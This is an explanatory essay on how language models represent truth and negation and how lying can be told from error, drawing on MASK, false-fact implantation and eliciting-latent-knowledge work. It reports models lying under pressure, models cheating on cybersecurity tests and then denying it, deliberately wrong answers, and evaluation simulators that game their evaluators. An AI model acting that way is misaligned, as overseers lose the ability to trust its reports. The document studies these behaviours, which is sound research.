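A network can encode the truth of a sentence and still answer wrongly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six open language models before and after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, whether or not the statements contained "not". Before post-training, several of the models did not use this information in their answers, a problem that post-training largely fixed.

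Laubrock traced the repair by copying internal states between versions of a model. From the middle layers on, the difference lay in the activations for the tokens after the statement, including the question, and no longer in those for the statement itself. So post-training mainly changed how the network used an existing encoding to answer. This may be an example of what Hofweber and colleagues argue, that training for truthfulness can turn a representation into a belief by changing what the representation is for. However, post-training does not always help. When models had to judge whether people or AI systems had written certain German texts, probes again did well, but post-training made the answers worse on average.

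*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Six open models preferred the right completion 92% to 97% of the time on prompts without negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time on prompts with it. Yet adding the negation shifted the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. The models were processing "not", but attention heads in later layers promoted words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog". Blocking attention in the later layers raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64% and 69%.

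Recent commercial models have related problems with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary version of a question correctly, it gave the same answer ("Madrid") to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it.

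The two studies reached different conclusions about the mechanism. Zhou and colleagues found that networks mainly build a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". Yoon and colleagues found that networks suppress the original answer and promote a favourite alternative from the same category. The tasks differ enough that both accounts may be right. In either case, a reply of "Madrid" is poor evidence that a network believes Madrid is not the capital. The network more likely believes that Madrid is the capital and has mishandled the question.

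Some networks also seem to work out negated sentences from their parts. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave models assumptions such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether claims such as "John visited PlaceA" were true, false or undecided. They proposed that a network checks whether two sentences describe the same event, and separately whether both affirm it or both deny it. To test this, they replaced a small part of the network's internal state with the corresponding part from another prompt. When they used this method to switch the claim between affirmative and negative, the answer changed as predicted in at least 77% of cases in Phi-4 Mini and 88% in Qwen3-8B.

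Open worlds treat ¬φ as a sentence unrelated to φ, so they give no reason to expect this result. It favours models in which the truth of ¬φ depends on that of φ, at least for short sentences. But Doan and colleagues ran the full analysis on only two networks, and four of the seven networks they considered did poorly even at recognising that two sentences described different events.

The direction that best detects truth may also differ from the one that most affects behaviour. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some truth directions work across many subjects and others only in one. The general directions detected truth well, but changing activations along the specific ones had more effect on behaviour. One suggested explanation is that a general direction is a blend of specific ones and has no effect of its own. If so, a probe could meet the standards of accuracy and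 uniformity without finding anything the network uses.

### Training a network to believe something false

Researchers can test more broadly whether a network uses a belief by giving it a new one and seeing what changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the falsehood persuasively in the prompt, editing the network's weights directly, and training it further on 40,000 generated documents that treated the falsehood as true.

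They then tested whether the false fact affected related tasks by asking the network to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Prompting the network and training it on documents both changed its answers to fit the false fact, but editing it directly mostly did not.

These tests do not show that the network's beliefs are closed under consequence. The documents were generated from descriptions that included possible implications of each falsehood, so the network may have learned some consequences from the documents instead of inferring them. It could also write out its estimates rather than answer immediately. When Balesni and colleagues required an immediate answer, networks could not combine facts they had learned separately.

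It is also unclear what else someone should believe after accepting a falsehood. Another implanted falsehood was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Someone who believed this would have to change other beliefs about planets or find a reason to keep them. Logic shows which combinations of beliefs are inconsistent but not which belief to give up. Slocum and colleagues dealt with this by describing in detail, for each falsehood, a world where it was true.

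The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the false facts. Networks that had only read a falsehood in the prompt often abandoned it when told to answer from first principles, or when another model argued against it. Networks trained on documents usually kept it, and sometimes argued that the other model should accept it. Up to 1,200 tokens of written reasoning made almost no difference. This is evidence against the assumption that more computation steadily exposes false beliefs, at least when the reasoning starts from the belief itself.

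The gravity example fits an access table better than a single set of accessible worlds. The trained network used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also tried truth probes. A probe trained on ordinary facts classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. It gave the same result for the prompted networks, even though those stopped affirming the falsehoods under pressure. Similarly, people can accept a claim for the sake of argument, reason from it, and then drop it. So a network can encode a sentence as true, and even act on it for a while, without continuing to affirm it under pressure.

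In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller network and trained probes specifically to separate false statements from true ones. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the network's original training data ended. The researchers point out that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the network disbelieves the false statements. For example, the generated documents contained unusually many expressions of surprise, and the probes may have detected traces of those.

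### Can researchers log a network's beliefs?

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues for the more ambitious aim of explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. The central challenge is thought logging, Chalmers's term for recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time.

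Current methods provide only parts of such a log. A truth probe needs someone to supply the sentence, so it cannot find an unexpected belief on its own. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that often match recognisable concepts, do not need a list of sentences. But finding active features for "6,299" and "prime" does not show whether the network believes 6,299 is prime, believes it isn't, or is only considering the question. Written reasoning contains whole sentences, but networks increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning.

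Even with better tools, researchers would need a theory of belief to decide what belongs in the log. If belief is closed under logical consequence, the entry "the school has 6,299 students" requires infinitely many others. A log would be more useful if each entry recorded the sentence, the situations in which the network can use it, and the computation it needs to do so. For example, the log might record that the network can use the number of students immediately in any task, but can use the fact that this number is prime only after about 2,000 tokens of written reasoning. Researchers could check both entries by giving the network new tasks that require these facts.

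## Judging honesty when a speaker may not have drawn the consequence

Such a log could help us tell lies from mistakes. If a language model says that a school can divide its 6,299 students into a few equal teams, the log would show whether the model could have used the fact that 6,299 is prime when it made that claim. To call the claim a lie, we also need a precise definition of lying.

### Lies, errors and omissions

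*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) follows a standard philosophical definition, by which a speaker lies if it states something it believes to be false, intending the hearer to accept it as true. A speaker who believes a falsehood and states it makes an honest error. A speaker misleads by omission if it withholds something it believes so that the hearer forms or keeps a false belief. A speaker can also make a statement without believing it or its negation, as students do when they guess in an exam. Presenting a guess as fact is a fault, but it isn't a lie by the definition of lying above.

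Assuming logical omniscience distorts judgments of omission as well as lying. Suppose someone tells a teacher who is planning teams how many students there are, and the number is prime. On the standard semantics, the speaker already believes that it is prime, and so seems to be withholding that fact. But a speaker who has never done the 22 divisions needed to check whether the number is prime has no such belief to withhold.

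In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception using only facts about behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definitions, which apply to games between agents:

- An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.
- An agent intends to cause an outcome if it chose its policy for the sake of that outcome. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, it would not mind switching to some alternative policy.
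- S deceives T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S does not believe φ.

In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it can defend or retreat. An opponent sees what the signaller does but not how strong it is, and wants to attack only a weak one. The signaller gains 2 points if the opponent does not attack. It also gains 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if the signaller retreats.

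Suppose the signaller is weak. The opponent holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. If it had seen that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. The opponent therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller intends to prevent the attack, because if the opponent were never going to attack, the signaller would rather retreat and collect all 3 points. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, so it deceives the opponent.

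The signaller has observed its own type, but by the same definition it does not believe that it is weak either, because it would have defended in both cases. The third condition requires only that the deceiver lack a belief, so this kind of deception is broader than lying and can include a guess made to influence someone.

The definition of belief is also hard to apply to mathematics, since no observation could show an agent that 6,299 is not prime. We could add a variable for whether 6,299 is prime and set it to "no" in some runs of the game, but those runs would be impossible worlds.

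### Accepting two premises and denying the conclusion

Suppose a system tells researchers that it accepts s ("the school has 6,299 students") and s → q ("if so, the number of students is prime"). Later it tells a user ¬q, intending the user to believe it. If the system believed q, it lied. If it believed ¬q, it made an honest error, and if it believed neither, it guessed.

| Theory | Does the system believe q? | Verdict on its statement |
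|---|---|---|
| Standard semantics | Yes | A lie |
| Unrestricted impossible worlds | It depends on which worlds we choose | Any of the three |
| Awareness as vocabulary | Yes, because anyone who can say ¬q has the vocabulary for q | A lie |
| Access table | Yes, if both premises are available in the row for the user's question | A lie in that case, otherwise an error or a guess |
| Bjerring and Skipper's steps | Only if it has already drawn the conclusion | An error or a guess until then |
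| Step logic | Yes, from one step after it holds both premises | A lie, unless it answered before that step |
| Algorithm with a bound | Yes, if its procedure says "yes" to q in time | A lie after "yes", an error after "no", otherwise a guess |

In the standard semantics and the vocabulary model, an honest error is impossible here if the system has at least one accessible world, because ¬q is false at every such world.

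On Bjerring and Skipper's model, the system did not lie, but it could have derived q with one use of modus ponens, which suggests that it was careless. Zheng and colleagues describe a norm on which a speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for the speaker to believe it, and partly for that reason. A system that holds both premises for q breaks this norm by asserting ¬q, even if it has not noticed the connection. The case for carelessness is much weaker if deriving q would have taken 22 divisions.

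The algorithmic verdict is the easiest to check, because researchers can ask about q directly in a setting where the system has no reason to mislead them. But the question may prompt the system to infer q, so a "yes" only suggests that the system already believed q when it spoke to the user.

### Too much closure and too little

In this invented example, a system makes 200 statements of the form "not B" after accepting A and "if A, then B". In 60 cases it had worked out B and wanted to mislead. In the other 140 it had not worked out B and believed what it said. The table shows how four rules for ascribing belief would classify these statements.

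| The system believes B if… | Statements classed as lies | Honest errors among them | Lies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B follows from what it accepts | 200 | 140 | 0 |
| It has already affirmed B to researchers, who never asked | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| It says "yes" to B without written reasoning | 65 | 15 | 10 |
| It says "yes" to B within 2,000 tokens | 170 | 112 | 2 |

The first rule makes a poor reasoner look like a habitual liar. Developers who penalised the system for lying would mostly be penalising mistakes in logic, and might only teach it to stop accepting the premises. The second rule is just as bad because it is too lenient. An assistant could confirm that a loan is overdue and that an overdue loan puts the company in default, then tell investors that the company is not in default. The rule would excuse this because the assistant had never affirmed the conclusion.

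It seems fairest to allow the system as much computation as it had when it made the statement, since neither of the other two rules is right for every statement. If it answered the user immediately, researchers should require an immediate answer about B, and if it wrote 2,000 tokens first, they should allow 2,000. Some errors will remain, because a system can use its tokens for something else, and a determined liar can also lie to the researchers.

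### The MASK benchmark

MASK similarly compares a language model's statements with its beliefs, but mostly about facts the model can recall without inference. Ren and colleagues collected 1,500 examples, published 1,000, and kept 500 private to detect overfitting. Each example has a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, the correct answer, and a human-written pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. Most examples also include neutral questions about the same proposition.

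In a sample from Inspect Evals' *MASK*, an open implementation of the benchmark, the model plays a communications officer who must protect a man's reputation "by any means necessary". A user demands a bare yes or no on whether the man committed voter fraud, which he did. In separate conversations, the model is an ordinary assistant and gets neutral questions about the case.

Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. They use another language model to extract what each reply implies about the proposition. If the neutral answers conflict, the example counts as "no belief". If they agree with each other but the pressured statement contradicts them, the statement counts as a lie. Evasive replies do not count as lies. When people labelled 150 examples, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

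The study covered 30 language models available in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to score lower on honesty (−0.60). Telling two small Llama 2 models to be honest raised their scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points.

Ren and colleagues also checked whether a model would admit to lying. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, they asked it a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest. This supports the verdicts, although the follow-up question could also have prompted GPT-4o to think about the facts for the first time.

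The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so examples where a model has no consistent belief raise its score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has consistent beliefs in 40 of 100 examples and lies in 20 of those, while a large model has them in 80 and lies in 32. The small model scores 80% and the large one 68%, even though the small model lies in 50% of the cases where it has a consistent belief and the large one in 40%. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often, so this scoring effect could explain part of the negative correlation. Inspect Evals can adjust the scores for missing beliefs.

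### What MASK counts as a belief

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when it is under no pressure to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. This is close to Soysal's algorithmic belief, but it makes a neutral prompt the standard condition and requires the answer to be stable. It requires very little closure, since the model only has to answer up to five questions about one proposition consistently. This is sensible for recalled facts, and it avoids calling a model a liar because of a remote consequence of what it accepts.

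However, the definition doesn't fix how much computation the model can use. In the sample from Inspect Evals, one neutral question includes an instruction to reason before answering, while the pressure prompt allows only "yes" or "no". This difference probably matters little for a question about a known fraud case. But if the question were whether 6,299 is prime, a model might answer correctly after reasoning and wrongly without it, and the benchmark would count the wrong answer as a lie. A version of MASK for facts the model has to infer would need to allow the same amount of computation in both conditions.

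One of the six types of example uses a different notion of belief. The prompt supplies the relevant facts, and the model is assumed to believe them. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that this type has no neutral questions.

### Role-play and beliefs that change with the context

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) challenge that assumption in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A deception detector is a method, often a probe, meant to signal when a system is trying to deceive someone. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples do not yet exist for the strategic deception that matters most, because the labels depend on what the system believes and wants.

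In one MASK example, the model is cast as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, contradicting the facts in its prompt, so the answer would count as dishonest under MASK. But Gemini also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. It may therefore have been playing a role rather than lying, like an actor who says false things on stage to an audience that knows it is watching a play.

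Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK prompts were likely to appear in real use. The larger and newer models rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who would write MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer.

This does not show that Gemini regarded the scene as fiction while it was answering the President. Smith and colleagues point out that asking a model about realism may itself make it consider the matter. So "nobody here is being deceived" is another consequence that the model may not have drawn from what it had read. If we assume too much closure here, we excuse real lies, because a model with enough evidence that a scene is artificial would automatically count as believing that it is.

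xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) illustrates how much may depend on the treatment of role-play. In 2025 xAI had made a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK its criterion for releasing a model. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the benchmark has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". The 2026 card instead uses a corrected version of MASK, which does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. The dishonesty rate was 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. These figures cannot be compared with Grok 2's 63.0%, since both the models and the grading changed, and xAI does not explain in the card how graders establish that a model is aware of role-playing.

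A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini maintained this under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when they presented convincing evidence or used prompts close to a jailbreak. But "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this lasting effect, and Gemini almost always dropped a character from MASK when told "You can stop roleplaying now". They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest error, although it contradicts what Gemini says in a neutral conversation.

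The problem affects any test that elicits a belief in one context and a statement in another. An access table can represent Gemini's two answers in separate rows, one for each context. The statement is then a lie only if the truth is available in the row for the context where the model makes it. To check this, researchers would have to question the model in that context, where a model that is keeping up a lie will probably lie to them too.

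Some false statements involve no plan to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues compare a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice with a dog that has learned to whine at the door when it wants to play. The owner thinks the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may have no view of what the owner thinks. One can test this by making the owner visibly sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its strategy. In another case, Gemma 3 had to answer with a single letter and was told that the correct one would help to build a biological weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, but this was hardly deception, because it then explained that it had done so to obstruct the user.

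Smith and colleagues suggest that systems that act may be easier to judge than systems that only talk. If a chatbot contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement expresses its belief, whereas an agent's actions can show which one it relies on. Constantin (2026) reports such a case in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A model that can still see the record of its actions needs almost no inference to say what it did. It may need more to recognise that the action was cheating, so asking about the particular action tests honesty better than asking "did you cheat?"

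### Why feedback cannot guarantee honesty

Developers could try to train systems not to lie, instead of detecting their lies. The main obstacle is getting a system to report honestly what it may know but its developers cannot observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 as "eliciting latent knowledge". Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on a system's answers cannot guarantee honest reports.

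A causal model, which is a set of variables with probabilities and causal links, represents the environment. A second causal model represents the agent's beliefs. Let Y be the variable that a question is about, o the agent's observation, and P_A the probabilities in the agent's model.

- The answer y is truthful if Y = y.
- The answer y is honest if P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′, so that y is the agent's best guess.

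A football referee who relies on a linesman will sometimes be honest but not truthful, because even a linesman who is right 99% of the time makes mistakes. Friedl and colleagues show that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem enough.

But an evaluator can only reward answers that it judges to be true. An agent could learn to give whatever answer the evaluator would accept, and Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator. Their two main theorems concern agents that are robustly capable, meaning that they answer optimally, as measured by the reward, under every relevant change in the environment:

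- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator.
- Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training cases, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

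One of the paper's examples illustrates the short proof of the second theorem. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label used in training is right. During training, an honest agent and an agent that predicts the engineer's labels give the same answers and receive the same rewards, so the feedback does not favour the honest one. Their answers differ only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem shows that training may produce the wrong agent, but not how likely this is.

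Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The first theorem also requires that an answer affect only the reward. They further assume that all agents make optimal use of their models of the world, which leaves out differences in computing power.

### Would a bounded notion of belief avoid the theorem?

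The last assumption makes the agents logically omniscient. If an agent's model of the world contains arithmetic, that model assigns probability 1 to "6,299 is prime", so "prime" is the only honest answer. An agent that cannot do the divisions and says "not prime" would count as dishonest.

We can repair the definition by using the credences that an agent can compute within a bound. An agent that has looked only at the last digit has a credence of about 0.29 that 6,299 is prime, so its honest answer is "not prime", although 6,299 is prime. Honesty and truthfulness can therefore differ even when the answer depends only on the number itself. This also undermines the proof of the first theorem, which relies on a capable agent knowing better than the evaluator. A limited agent may share the evaluator's mistake and honestly repeat it.

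The second theorem's argument still works under the bounded definition of honesty. Suppose an evaluator tests whether numbers are prime by dividing them by every prime up to 67. This test is always correct for numbers below 5,041, the square of the next prime, 71, and training uses only such numbers. One agent learns to keep dividing for as long as necessary, another learns to predict the evaluator's verdict, and both get perfect scores in training. When asked whether 6,319 (71 × 89) is prime, the first agent says no and the second says yes. If the second agent could itself have found the factor 71 within the bound, its answer is dishonest under the bounded definition too.

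Limits on computation might help in another way if developers favoured agents that use less of it, since the theorem applies only when the training strategy favours neither agent. That would help if predicting the evaluator took more work than answering honestly. Here predicting takes less work, because the simulator never needs more than 19 divisions, while the honest agent needs 22 for 6,299. Developers could also use evidence from the network's activations to choose between the agents, since the theorem covers only strategies that depend on behaviour. They would then need a probe that separates the network's own view from the evaluator's, but in the experiment with film reviews, unsupervised probes picked up a character's opinion instead.

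### Judging statements without ascribing beliefs

Smith and colleagues consider avoiding the problem by checking only whether a system's statements are false, whatever it believes. This is often enough, since a user who needs a correct answer may not care why an answer is wrong. But it treats the honest referee as no better than a corrupt one, and it passes a liar who happens to say something true. It also requires someone to know the truth, which developers trying to elicit latent knowledge do not. The MASK results suggest that the difference between accuracy and honesty matters in practice, because the larger models were more accurate about facts but did not lie less.

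Consistency is another standard. If a system accepts s and s → q and then says ¬q, we can report, without deciding what it believes, that the three statements cannot all be true. This warns the user but does not show which statement to reject. Consistency also differs from honesty, since a careful liar can be consistent and a sincere system can fail the test, as Gemini does when it sincerely takes itself to be Qwen. A fair test must also limit how much inference it expects of the system, since otherwise every mistake in arithmetic would count as an inconsistency with the axioms.

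If we don't attribute beliefs to a system, we also lose predictions about what it will do next. Suppose one system says by mistake that 6,299 is not prime, and another says it as a lie. If we ask both to arrange 6,299 students in equal rows, the first may keep looking for an arrangement, while the second already knows there isn't one. If we give them time to do the 22 divisions that test whether 6,299 is prime, the first will probably correct its answer, but the extra time won't make the second honest.
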